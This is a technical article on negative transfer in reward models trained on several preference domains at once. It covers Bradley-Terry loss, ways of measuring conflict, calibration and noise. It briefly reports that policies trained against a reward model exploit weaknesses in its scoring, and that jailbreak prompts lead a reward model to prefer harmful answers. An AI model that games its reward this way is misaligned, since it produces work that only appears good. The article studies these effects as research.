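# Negative transfer between value domains in a single reward model

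## Reward models and the domains they judge

Negative transfer is a loss of performance on one task caused by training a model on other tasks at the same time. A reward model, which scores an AI system's responses during training, shows negative transfer when it judges one kind of response worse because it also learned to judge other kinds. Developers run into this problem because they want a language model to be helpful, refuse to assist with harm, get mathematics right, and write code that runs. They collect preferences about each of these and often train one reward model on all of them. How much this harms the model's judgments depends on what goes into the model and how its scores are used.

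### From comparisons to a score

Most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. Lambert gives this as a core reason why preference data works in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and chooses one. The training record contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Annotators often also mark how strongly they prefer their choice, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers usually discard the strength and keep only the direction. "Chosen" means only that the response was judged better than the other, and both may be wrong.

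Because human labels are expensive (Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000), many teams use another language model to choose the preferred response. In some fields, such as mathematics, a script can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, so no one has to choose. Image generators such as Midjourney show users several pictures and record which one they select.

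*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the most important dataset for this subject. Anthropic hired crowdworkers to chat with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and choose between two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness sessions, workers asked for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness sessions, they tried to elicit toxic language or help with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, which was then treated as the worse of the two. Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Its own researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

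The two halves of this dataset differ in more than the value they represent. The worker's pick continues the conversation, so helpfulness conversations drift towards better replies and harmlessness conversations towards worse ones. There are roughly 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, and nearly all the comparisons from the later, stronger models are in the helpfulness half. Bai and colleagues regretted part of this design because the harmlessness half shows what a model should avoid but contains little about how to reply skilfully to a harmful request. If a reward model trained on both halves shows interference, it could come from the values, the way Anthropic collected the data, or both. The dataset is still heavily used. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) counted over 28,000 monthly downloads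 in October 2026 and more than 501 public reward models trained on it.

To build a reward model from such records, engineers start with a copy of a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. They replace the layer that makes this prediction with a scalar head, a small linear layer that converts the model's internal vector at the last token into one number. The resulting model takes a prompt and a response as input and outputs a score, *r*.

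The link between scores and choices is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength *p* and says that item *i* beats item *j* with probability *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). As Lambert shows, writing each strength as e^*r* and dividing through turns this into σ(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the parameters that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. That is the same as minimising, on average over all pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss:

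L = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. The table applies it using natural logarithms. The last column gives the size of the slope, which measures how strongly the pair influences the gap in the next training step.

| Score gap (preferred minus rejected) | Implied probability of the human choice | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
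| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

At a gap of 0, the model has no preference between the two responses. A gap of 1 cuts the loss by more than half. By a gap of 3, the loss is so small that the pair has almost no influence on further training. In the last row, the model is just as confident but prefers the wrong response. The loss is about sixty times larger than at a gap of 3, and the slope is close to its maximum of 1. Pairs that a model gets confidently wrong therefore dominate its updates, whichever domain they come from.

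Lambert also points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. The constant can even differ between prompts, because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. The loss never compares a proof with a refusal, so it does not directly put their scores on a common scale.

Developers then use the scores to train the policy, the language model that users will eventually talk to. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Bai and colleagues subtracted a small penalty from the score r for drifting from the original model, making the total reward r − λ·KL, where KL measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved and λ was 0.001. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of N candidate answers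 to a user's question.

Errors in the scores carry over into the policy trained on them. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained policies against one while checking them with the other. The two models' scores were similar early in training, but later the model that supplied the reward gave higher scores than the independent one, a sign that the policy had found weaknesses in its scoring. A reward model that is poor in one domain can pass that weakness on to the policy in the same way.

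### Scores and written verdicts

Unlike a scalar reward model, a generative reward model, or judge, keeps the language model's ability to write, and it produces a written assessment followed by a verdict. Some judges are ordinary chat models instructed to compare two answers, explain the comparison, ignore order and length, and end with a letter for the winner. Others are trained for the task. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the judge writes its reasoning and verdict, then earns a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise. Good and bad reasoning therefore earn the same reward when they lead to the same verdict. A judge can also assess a single response, as in *IRPM* (2026), where it writes a critique and then gives a number. Because the text is randomly sampled, the same response can receive different numbers on different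 runs.

It is unsettled whether judges or scalar models evaluate responses better. Lambert's textbook reports that judges score lower than scalar models on reward-model tests. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) rates judges as more expensive to run but usually better on unfamiliar data. *RRC* (2026) has the cleanest comparison, using the same preference data and the same 3-billion-parameter starting model for both. The judge was significantly better at ranking responses, but using its verdict probabilities as the reward for a policy brought only marginal gains. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) found that scalar models fit their training distribution more closely and generalise less well beyond it.

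Other results favour scalar models, or neither type. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tested 24 reward models on diverse preferences, scalar models struck the best balance between accuracy and consistency, and judges did badly on writing. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that models which critique before they score do not consistently beat scalar ones, and that small reasoning judges do worse than even weak scalar models. Writing out reasons seems to help with ranking and unfamiliar tasks, provided the model is large enough to reason well.

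The difference in design between judges and scalar models could matter a good deal for negative transfer. A judge can write out which standard applies to a prompt before it compares the answers, while a scalar model has to do both in a single pass that outputs one number. Finding interference in one design is therefore only modest evidence about the other.

### What "domain" covers

Here, a domain is a body of preference data with its own prompts and its own standard of judgment. Papers use the word for at least four kinds of thing: values such as helpfulness and harmlessness, skills such as mathematics and code, tasks such as summarization and rating generated images, and data sources, each collected by one team with its own annotators and rating habits. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) combines about 236,000 image and video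 examples from existing datasets and deliberately keeps their different score ranges and rating styles. A model trained on such a mixture has to handle new tasks and new sources together.

The most important distinction among these domains is between skills and values. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trains policies for reasoning, checks mathematics with fast symbolic rules and code by running it, and uses a reward model for alignment and creative writing. Whether a proof is correct does not depend on the annotator's opinion or on whether the model also learns about code, so two skill domains seldom require opposite judgments of the same response. If joint training hurts one of them, the likely causes are limited capacity, too little data or a poor training procedure, all of which can be fixed.

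Helpfulness and harmlessness can require opposite judgements of the same answer. If a user asks for a plan to rob a bank, a more effective plan is the better answer by helpfulness alone, but harmlessness favours a refusal. Increasing the reward model's capacity does not remove this conflict, because someone still has to decide which standard applies. Evidence that mathematics and code are compatible is therefore weak evidence about helpfulness and harmlessness, and a conflict between those two values does not prove that skills conflict too.

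Published groupings often combine different value domains. Tanwar and Atanasova group chat and reasoning evaluations under helpfulness and all safety-related evaluations under harmlessness. Mathematics therefore counts as a helpfulness task, although its labels depend on correctness. The harmlessness group also includes a set of innocent questions that sound dangerous but should be answered. A reward model that always favours refusals would get those questions wrong, which would lower its harmlessness score.

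Those tasks come from three public benchmarks that recur throughout research on reward models:

- *RewardBench*: Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, assembled 2,985 prompts in four sections (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), each with one chosen and one rejected response, so that random guessing scores 50%.
- *RM-Bench*: Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, covered chat, code, mathematics and safety, and wrote each response in three styles to see whether a wrong but longer or better-formatted answer wins.
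- *RewardBench 2*: Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, raised the difficulty with 1,865 mostly new prompts in six domains and, in most of them, one right answer among four, which lowers the chance level to 25%.

Accuracy on these sets is a convenient but imperfect measure of a reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, a higher *RewardBench* score went with worse results after policy training. Malik and colleagues report that scores on their newer set correlate well with performance in best-of-N selection. For policy training, however, they say the reward model should come from the same model family as the policy, or results can fall sharply however high it scores. Averages across domains also obscure wide variation. The leading model in Malik and colleagues' 2025 table scored 96.7% on safety but 66.3% on following precise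 instructions.

### Why developers want one model, and why they hesitate

A specialist is a reward model or judge that learns from only one domain. A unified reward model learns from several domains with one set of parameters. One practical argument for a unified model is that a team using specialists has to train, store and run one for every domain, and decide which one applies to each prompt. Many prompts fit more than one domain. For example, a request for code that breaks into a network belongs to both code and safety.

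Pooling also helps when one domain has little data. Wang and colleagues had only 10,000 comparison pairs for video generation, far fewer than for images, and expected that learning to judge images would partly make up for the shortage. They also hoped for a model that could adapt to a broad range of visual tasks, whereas earlier reward models each served one or two. Broad reward models have a similar appeal for text. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a single 8-billion-parameter reward model scored both mathematics and chat prompts while a policy trained on the mixture. The policy kept its gains in mathematics and achieved most of the available gains in open-ended chat. However, the experiment used an existing reward model, so it does not show how much broad training had weakened the reward model itself.

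According to Su and colleagues, a general judge must check mathematics step by step, reason about edge cases in code, and recognize a user's intent in matters of safety. They describe a "seesaw effect", in which training for one of these erodes another. A scalar model has the further problem of having to reduce everything to one number. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, describes preferences as "multidimensional, squashed into one number".

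Evidence is mixed on whether a single reward model can learn different values well. Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that a reward model could learn from helpfulness and harmlessness data together, and that larger models did this better. Tanwar and Atanasova used much smaller models and data from the same source, and found that a model trained on mixed data often performed worse than models trained on a single domain.

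## Defining and measuring negative transfer

Whether the weaker results of Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed models count as a loss depends on which specialist a unified model should match. A different choice can change the size of the loss or even turn it into a gain.

### Choosing a specialist to compare with

The idea comes from transfer learning, in which engineers who have little data for one task (the target) add data from another (the source). According to *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020), Rosenstein and colleagues were the first to find in experiments that this can backfire when the tasks are too dissimilar. Descriptions of the effect stayed informal until Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, proposed measuring a gap:

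negative transfer gap = R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T))

A is a training algorithm, S the source data, T the target data, and R the trained model's expected loss on the target task. The symbol ∅ means that the algorithm gets no source data. A positive gap means that the source data did harm. Both sides use the same algorithm because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a gap measured against the best conceivable target-only method might come from the difference in methods rather than the source data.

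For a reward model, the target is one domain and the source is all the others. Most papers on reward models report accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, so the gap for a domain *d* becomes:

gap(d) = specialist's accuracy on d − unified model's accuracy on d

The gap and the transfer have opposite signs, so a positive gap means negative transfer. This definition does not specify how much data, computation and capacity the specialist gets. Suppose a team trains an 8-billion-parameter unified reward model in one pass over 10,000 harmlessness pairs and 30,000 helpfulness pairs, and the model judges 74% of harmlessness test pairs correctly. The table compares it with four possible harmlessness specialists. All the numbers are invented.

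| What the specialist matches | Specialist's size and training | Specialist's accuracy | Gap in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain data | 8 billion parameters, the same 10,000 harmlessness pairs, one pass | 72% | −2 | Positive transfer |
| Compute | 8 billion parameters, the same 10,000 pairs, four passes | 75% | +1 | Negative transfer |
| Total data | 8 billion parameters, 40,000 harmlessness pairs, one pass | 78% | +4 | Negative transfer |
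| Total parameters | 4 billion parameters, with the other 4 billion left for a helpfulness specialist; 10,000 pairs, one pass | 70% | −4 | Positive transfer |

Comparing a unified model with a harmlessness-only model trained on the same harmlessness pairs tests whether the helpfulness pairs were worth adding. If the harmlessness-only model instead gets as many pairs as the unified model has in total, the comparison tests whether the team should have spent its whole annotation budget on harmlessness. A unified model can easily lose this second comparison without any interference, because 30,000 more harmlessness pairs will usually teach a model more about harmlessness than 30,000 pairs about something else. Matching the parameter count matters to a team with a fixed amount of memory for running its reward models.

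Here, a comparable specialist has the same domain data, starting model and size as the unified model, and developers train both until accuracy on validation data stops improving. In the example, the one-pass specialist had not finished learning, so its 2-point deficit may be due to its short training. To find out, the team would have to train the unified model for longer too.

Tanwar and Atanasova's experiment comes close to this standard. They trained every model for two passes over its data and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. The mixed model was trained on all the data that either specialist was, so a shortage of data cannot explain its worse results. *Vintix II* (2026) reports a similar comparison for control tasks. Its single-domain models had the same architecture and settings as a ten-domain model and were trained on the same number of tokens from their domain. The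 ten-domain model matched or beat them, and on the training tasks of Meta-World, a robotics benchmark, it scored 0.85 while the single-domain model scored 0.65.

Whether transfer counts as negative also depends on how much data the domain has. Wang and colleagues note that a specialist trained on very little data is easy to beat, while with abundant data even a slightly different source can do harm. Two domains might therefore help each other at 1,000 pairs each and interfere at 100,000. The gap is undefined for a held-out task, which has no data to train a specialist on.

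A gap describes one domain in one mixture. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), which studied policies, found that adding puzzles to mathematics training raised the mathematics score from 47.48 to 49.72, but that puzzle scores were lower with every mixture than with puzzle-only training. An average within a domain can also hide gains and losses on individual problems. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a policy trained on several domains with a mathematics specialist on 30 competition problems. The multi-domain policy did better on 16, worse on 11 and equally well on 3.

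### Forgetting and failure on other domains

Papers often report two other kinds of loss alongside negative transfer. One occurs when a specialist does badly outside its own domain. Su and colleagues trained a judge on mathematics alone, and its accuracy on the safety part of *RewardBench* fell from 71.89% to 68.92%. Its accuracy on code, which it had also not trained on, rose from 86.79% to 91.57%. They list the safety loss among the trade-offs of mixed training, but this judge had trained on only one domain.

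Their other figures do show negative transfer. The mathematics specialist reached 96.42% on mathematics, 3.8 points higher than the 92.62% reached by a judge trained on mathematics, code and safety together. The gap was smaller on safety, where the specialist reached 83.92% and the joint judge 82.16%.

In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) also tested reward models trained on a single dataset on other datasets. They found that training on one of five preference datasets could lower accuracy on the others. This is good evidence that the preferences in the datasets follow different standards. A model trained on all five might still do well on each, since it would have seen examples of every standard.

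Forgetting, the other kind of loss, occurs when a model learns one domain, continues training on another, and gets worse at the first. In joint training, an update that damages harmlessness judgments raises the training loss on harmlessness pairs, and later batches counteract the damage. This correction is missing when the model trains further on helpfulness alone, so it can forget harmlessness badly even if it has ample capacity for both domains. Forgetting is therefore only weak evidence that joint training would fail.

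The terminology makes the two easy to confuse. *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2021) uses "negative transfer" to describe a network that learns task A and then task B, and does worse on B than a network that learned only B. In the paper's analysis, this happens when the tasks are dissimilar, and the effect depends strongly on how unequal the two sample sizes are. This sequential setup is a third case, and it also doesn't test joint training.

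An experiment can separate forgetting from joint-training loss by training models both sequentially and jointly. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) does this for policies, starting every run from the same 4-billion-parameter model. It compares four specialists, one each for code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, with a model trained on those domains in that order and a model trained on equal amounts of all four in every batch. Reward-model research would benefit from the same design, because its best-known measure of conflict relies on sequential training.

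### Alignment Dimension Conflict

In May 2024, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, introduced Alignment Dimension Conflict, or ADC, to measure how much the domains in a preference dataset compete. They call the domains "alignment dimensions". The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the whole dataset for 1,000 steps, and measure its accuracy *u*ₛ on each domain *s*, using 1,000 test pairs per domain.
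2. Make one copy of the model for each of the *n* domains, and train copy *i* for 4,000 more steps on domain *i* alone.
3. Measure each copy's accuracy ū on every other domain, and record how far it fell. A rise counts as zero.
4. Square the drops, and average them over all the copies and domains.

As a formula:

ADC = (1/n) Σᵢ [ (1/(n − 1)) Σₛ≠ᵢ (min{ūᵢ,ₛ − uₛ, 0})² ]

With two domains, ADC is the average of two squared drops in accuracy. If further training on helpfulness lowers harmlessness accuracy by 8 points, and further training on harmlessness lowers helpfulness accuracy by 10 points, ADC is (8² + 10²)/2 = 82.

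Wu and colleagues applied the measure to Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and to UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 comparisons covering helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They also built Hummer, a dataset meant to score low. They used GPT-4 to propose 37 quality dimensions for UltraFeedback's responses and condense them into six with minimal overlap: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. They then used GPT-4 to score the responses on each dimension, and assigned each pair to the dimension on which its two responses differed most.

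| Dataset | Domains | ADC | Square root of ADC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful-harmless | 2 | 85.04 | 9.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 67.23 | 8.2 |
| Hummer, ordinary sampling | 6 | 14.35 | 3.8 |
| Hummer, adaptive sampling | 6 | 11.04 | 3.3 |

Wu and colleagues describe conflict in the older datasets as eight to ten times that in Hummer. Much of that difference comes from squaring the drops in accuracy. Taking the square root gives a typical drop, which is less than three times as large for the helpful-harmless data as for Hummer. If the unit is squared percentage points, the typical drops are 9.2 points for the helpful-harmless data and 3.3 points for Hummer. They may be smaller, because Wu and colleagues write that they normalised the changes into "relative variation". For example, a relative drop of 9.2% from an accuracy of 70% is 6.4 points.

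Averaging also favours datasets with many domains. Six domains produce 30 drops. If two of the domains conflicted with each other as much as helpfulness and harmlessness do, and the other four conflicted with nothing, the ADC would be 2 × 85.04 / 30, or about 5.7, which is half of Hummer's score. A dataset can therefore have a low ADC even when two of its values conflict severely.

ADC measures forgetting relative to the model from step 1, which was trained on everything. The procedure never trains a specialist from scratch, so it can't show whether the step 1 model was already worse than a specialist would have been. ADC is useful to a developer who plans to specialise a general reward model later. For example, Wu and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which are prompts built to extract harmful answers. The model trained on the helpful-harmless data preferred the harmful answer in 46.2% of cases,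 and further training on helpfulness raised that by 6.2 percentage points.

### Measures since 2024

More recently, researchers have looked for conflict in the labels, in the outputs of trained models, and in the models' internal workings. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) count how often the response that scores higher on one objective scores lower on another. Developers can compute this conflict rate before training. They checked it against policies trained on two objectives at several relative weights. In HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, helpfulness and correctness conflicted in 2.7% of pairs, and policies improved on both at every weight. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77.4% of pairs, and policies that improved on one got worse on the other.

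The prediction failed on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4. Conflict rates there were only 16% to 19%, yet no policy improved on both objectives. Much of the apparent conflict came from how the policies wrote. Many had drifted into long, repetitive answers of up to about 970 words, and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 when Tsoi and Dönmez suppressed the repetition. They trained each policy with only one seed, but the result suggests that the effects of length can be mistaken for a conflict between values.

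*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compares trained reward models instead of labels. Two reward models, one per objective, score responses from a language model optimised for neither objective. The paper measures the share of response pairs that both models rank in the same order, which would be 50% by chance. Low agreement can also come from errors in the reward models. Two models that learned the same standard, each right 70% of the time and making independent errors, would agree on only 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²).

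The software library *reward-lens* (2026) compares objectives within a single reward model. For each objective, it takes pairs of responses that differ on that objective, subtracts the model's final-layer activations for the worse response from those for the better one, and averages the results into a direction. It computes the cosine of the angle between two objectives' directions, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are opposite. The library labels objectives as aligned above 0.5 and in conflict below −0.3. These cut-offs are conventions, and a given cosine does not correspond to a known loss of accuracy.

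Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, follow one policy through training on a combined score and measure how far each objective falls from its peak. With fixed weights on correctness, conciseness and clarity, one small model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell by 0.149, to 0.358. Most of the nine weighting methods they tested produced such falls on that model, but on another model of similar size only one did. They also derived a rule for a small training step:

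change in objective m ≈ η · Cov(rₘ, s)

Here η is the step size, *r*ₘ is the reward for objective *m*, and *s* is the combined score. The covariance is over the current policy's responses to each prompt, averaged across prompts. If responses with higher combined scores tend to be less accurate, the covariance for accuracy is negative and accuracy falls. The sign can change during training as the policy's responses change, so an objective can improve early and decline later.

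These measures can help predict or explain negative transfer, but none of them includes a specialist, so establishing negative transfer still requires a second training run on the domain alone.

### What accuracy misses

Even with the right specialist, accuracy gives an incomplete comparison because it ignores the size of the score gap. A reward model gets full credit for a pair whether it prefers the better response by 0.01 or by 10. The size matters because a policy in training receives the scores themselves. Zeng and colleagues found that reward models with better-calibrated scores tended to produce better-aligned policies.

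A reward model is well calibrated if it is right about as often as its scores imply. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(gap) is the model's confidence that the response with the higher score is the better one. To compute the expected calibration error, Zeng and colleagues sort the test pairs into *M* = 10 equal bins by confidence and compare confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

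|Bₘ| is the number of pairs in bin *m*, *N* the total number of pairs, acc(Bₘ) the share of the bin's pairs that the model gets right, and conf(Bₘ) its average confidence in them. In the next table, three invented reward models judge the same 100 pairs, and each gets 75 right. Gaps are in favour of whichever response the model prefers.

| Reward model | Score gaps | Accuracy | ECE | Average loss |
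|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 2.2 on 50 pairs (45 right), 0.4 on 50 pairs (30 right) | 75% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Unified model A | 3 on every pair | 75% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Unified model B | 0.2 on every pair | 75% | 0.20 | 0.65 |

The specialist is 90% confident on half of the pairs and 60% confident on the other half, and its accuracy matches its confidence on each half, so its calibration error is zero. Model A is 95% confident on every pair and right on 75%, so its error is |0.75 − 0.95| = 0.20. Model B is also right on 75% but only 55% confident, which gives the same error in the other direction. Both unified models match the specialist's overall accuracy of 75%, but their average loss is higher, so they show negative transfer under Wang and colleagues' definition.

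Calibration error can also miss negative transfer. If the team multiplied all of model A's scores by 0.37, every gap would become 1.1, the confidence would be 75%, and the calibration error would fall to zero. The loss would still be 0.56, above the specialist's 0.50, because model A gives clear and doubtful cases the same confidence. A thorough comparison therefore reports accuracy, calibration error and loss together.

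Real models show signs of such hidden damage. When Tanwar and Atanasova looked only at cases that the mixed model judged correctly, they found its scores closer to zero than the specialists' scores. They interpret this as worse calibration, but smaller score gaps are not always a fault. A model that is right 70% of the time should have a typical gap of only about 0.85, so a specialist with much larger gaps may be the overconfident one. Computing the calibration error for both would show which is better calibrated. Tanwar and Atanasova also measure behavioural retention, the share of the specialists' correct judgments that the mixed model also gets right.

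### Noise and unequal data

A gap between two reward models can also come from chance in training. The random seed sets the starting values of new parameters and the order of the data, so the same recipe gives different models with different seeds. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise as the standard deviation of final scores across such runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one of its own recipes with new seeds and found that the variance between runs was about twice the variance from having a limited number of test questions, which is the kind papers usually report. The paper acknowledges that its team had been reporting differences too small for their measurements to resolve.

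That ratio comes from a different task, but it gives a sense of scale. On 1,000 test pairs, a reward model with 75% accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. If the variance between runs is twice the sampling variance and the two models' errors are independent, a gap between one specialist and one unified model has to exceed roughly 6.6 points to be statistically significant at the 95% level. Testing both models on the same pairs or averaging several seeds lowers that threshold, while using a smaller test set raises it. One *RewardBench* subset has only 28 pairs, so a single changed judgment moves its score by 3.6 points.

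Tanwar and Atanasova used three seeds per model, and their validation results show why the spread across seeds matters as much as the gap between mixed and specialist models. The mixed version of GPT-2 Large averaged 64.67%, against 69.07% for the helpfulness specialist and 72.10% for the harmlessness specialist, but the mixed runs had a spread of 3.5 points. For the largest SmolLM2 model, the mixed version scored 73.17%, against 74.53% and 73.75% for the specialists. These gaps are much smaller, but they are firmer evidence of a loss because the spread was only 0.26 points.

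Unequal amounts of data can cause a drop in performance that running more seeds will not remove. Zeng and colleagues note that simply pooling datasets weights each one in the training loss by its share of the examples. In Anthropic's dataset, harmlessness supplies about 27% of the comparisons. Training judges adds another imbalance because domains with longer written assessments contribute more tokens.

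Wu and colleagues tested a more extreme case, mixing Hummer's six domains in the ratio 10:10:10:10:1:1, with tone and specificity as the two small domains. In batches of 128 pairs, each small domain supplied about three pairs. The resulting reward model did well on the large domains and badly on the small ones. A reward model trained only on tone for the same number of steps would have processed about forty times as many tone examples, counting repeats, so it would probably have scored higher on tone even if the other five domains did no harm.

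Sampling every domain equally reached only 70% to 95% of the performance of an adaptive method that checks accuracy during training and draws more pairs from whichever domains are lagging. Changing each domain's share of the training pairs can still help identify why a domain did worse. If the domain recovers when its share rises and the others hold steady, the mixture caused the original drop in performance. If every gain in one domain makes another worse, even with enough training for all of them, the domains conflict in a way that a better mixture cannot fix.

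## When one score can serve two values, and when it cannot

When a better mixture cannot repair a loss, a developer needs to know what caused it. The loss has four main possible causes, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

| Cause | What goes wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Label conflict | Two domains prefer opposite responses for inputs the model cannot tell apart | A decision about which standard should apply |
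| Unidentifiable domain | The input does not show which domain's standard applies | More information in the input |
| Too little capacity | The input is sufficient, but the model cannot represent the right rule | A larger or more flexible model |
| Poor optimization | The model could represent the right rule, but training does not find it | A different training procedure |

Conflicting labels and a domain the reward model cannot identify often occur together. Suppose a hospital's assistant and a public chatbot are both asked how much of a drug is safe. Annotators for the hospital prefer an exact figure, while annotators for the chatbot prefer advice to see a pharmacist. A reward model that receives only the question and the answers gets identical inputs with opposite labels. Adding a line of text that names the setting would remove this conflict, because each setting has one clear standard.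 It would not resolve the conflict over a request for a bank-robbery plan, because helpfulness and harmlessness both apply to that request in the same setting.

Training a reward model on domains it cannot distinguish can do harm even when the domains agree on the better response. If annotators prefer response A 95% of the time in one domain and 55% in another, a model trained on equal amounts of both learns 75%. It still picks A, so its accuracy does not change, but its confidence is 20 points too low in the first domain and 20 points too high in the second.

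### Label conflict in numbers

Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness data contain pairs that nothing in the text distinguishes. Helpfulness supplies 70% of the labels and always favours response A. Harmlessness supplies the other 30% and always favours B. If *g* is the score gap in A's favour, the average Bradley-Terry loss is:

L(g) = −0.7 log σ(g) − 0.3 log σ(−g)

The slope of this curve is σ(g) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = 0.7. This happens at a gap of g = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

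At that gap the model scores A higher every time, so it gets every harmlessness label wrong. A harmlessness specialist would get them all right, so the negative transfer on these pairs is 100 percentage points. If such pairs make up a tenth of the harmlessness test set, they add 10 points to the negative transfer for the whole domain. The average loss at the minimum is 0.61. A model with a hundred times as many parameters has the same minimum, and a better optimizer reaches it sooner but doesn't lower it.

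The mixture determines which domain the model gets wrong. With 51% helpfulness data and 49% harmlessness data, the best score gap shrinks to 0.04, but the model still gets every harmlessness label wrong. When the percentages are reversed, it gets every harmlessness label right and fails on helpfulness instead.

A calibration test that pools all the pairs would miss the problem. In the original example, the model is 70% confident in A and right on 70% of all the pairs, so its calibration error is zero. But on the harmlessness pairs alone, it is still 70% confident and always wrong.

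### Refusals and the interaction term

Some apparent conflicts disappear once the model takes the request into account. Let *c* be 1 if a response complies with a request and 0 if it refuses, and let *h* be 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it is not. The score r = c − 2ch gives:

| Request | Response | c | h | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Complies | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
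| Harmful | Complies | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Harmful | Refuses | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Compliance correctly scores higher for the harmless request, and refusal scores higher for the harmful one. The simpler score r = ac cannot produce both rankings for any value of *a*. If *a* is positive, compliance always scores higher. If it is negative, refusal always does, and if it is zero, the two always tie. Adding a separate term for harmful requests, to make r = ac + bh, doesn't change the rankings, because both responses answer the same request and *bh* cancels out of the difference between their scores.

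The product *ch* is an interaction term, which lets the value of complying depend on the request. If 70% of the requests are harmless, training the simpler score gives *a* = 0.85 and a model that always prefers compliance, the same result as in the label conflict above. Here, however, a single rule fits every label, and the model only needs to be able to represent it. Neural networks can build interaction terms in their hidden layers if the prompt shows whether the request is harmful.

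In Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, the prompt usually indicates which value should determine the score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) reports that reward models trained on both halves of the data learned to recognise the type of prompt, scoring responses to harmful prompts by harmlessness and responses to the rest by helpfulness. This fits Bai and colleagues' suggestion that large models first classify the request.

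This works because the two halves contain mostly different prompts. If a developer also collected labels for helpfulness alone on requests for bank-robbery plans, the labels would conflict and the interaction term would no longer fit all the data.

### Limits of the model and its training

A reward model that cannot represent the right rule may misrank a pair even when every annotator agrees on it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when training changes only the model's scalar head and leaves its internal features fixed. The same few parameters then determine every score gap. Training fits those parameters to the differences that appear in many pairs or strongly affect the loss, so the model can reverse a unanimous preference that depends on a weak feature. The proof, which the survey credits to Ge and colleagues,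 shows that such cases exist but not how common they are in practice.

Zeng and colleagues provide some evidence that a mixed reward model's size affects how well it compares with specialists. Their mixed model with 1.4 billion parameters was less accurate than the best specialist on all five of their preference datasets. The 7-billion-parameter model beat the specialists on three datasets, covering open-ended chat, questions answered with web search, and summaries. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it trailed them by less than the small model did. Increasing the size to 13 billion parameters did not significantly improve accuracy.

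The small model is from the Pythia family and the two larger ones are from Llama 2, so size may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the results are roughly what one would expect if limited capacity caused most of the losses and a smaller amount of label conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness remained.

Evidence for poor optimization is weaker. Zeng and colleagues also tried a training method that recalculates each dataset's weight in the loss for every batch. With the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy stayed at about 72%, while calibration error fell from 0.028 to 0.014. A model of the same size could therefore be better calibrated than ordinary training had made it. But changing the dataset weights also changes what the training minimizes, so part of the improvement may come from prioritizing the datasets differently.

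### Hidden context and the Borda count

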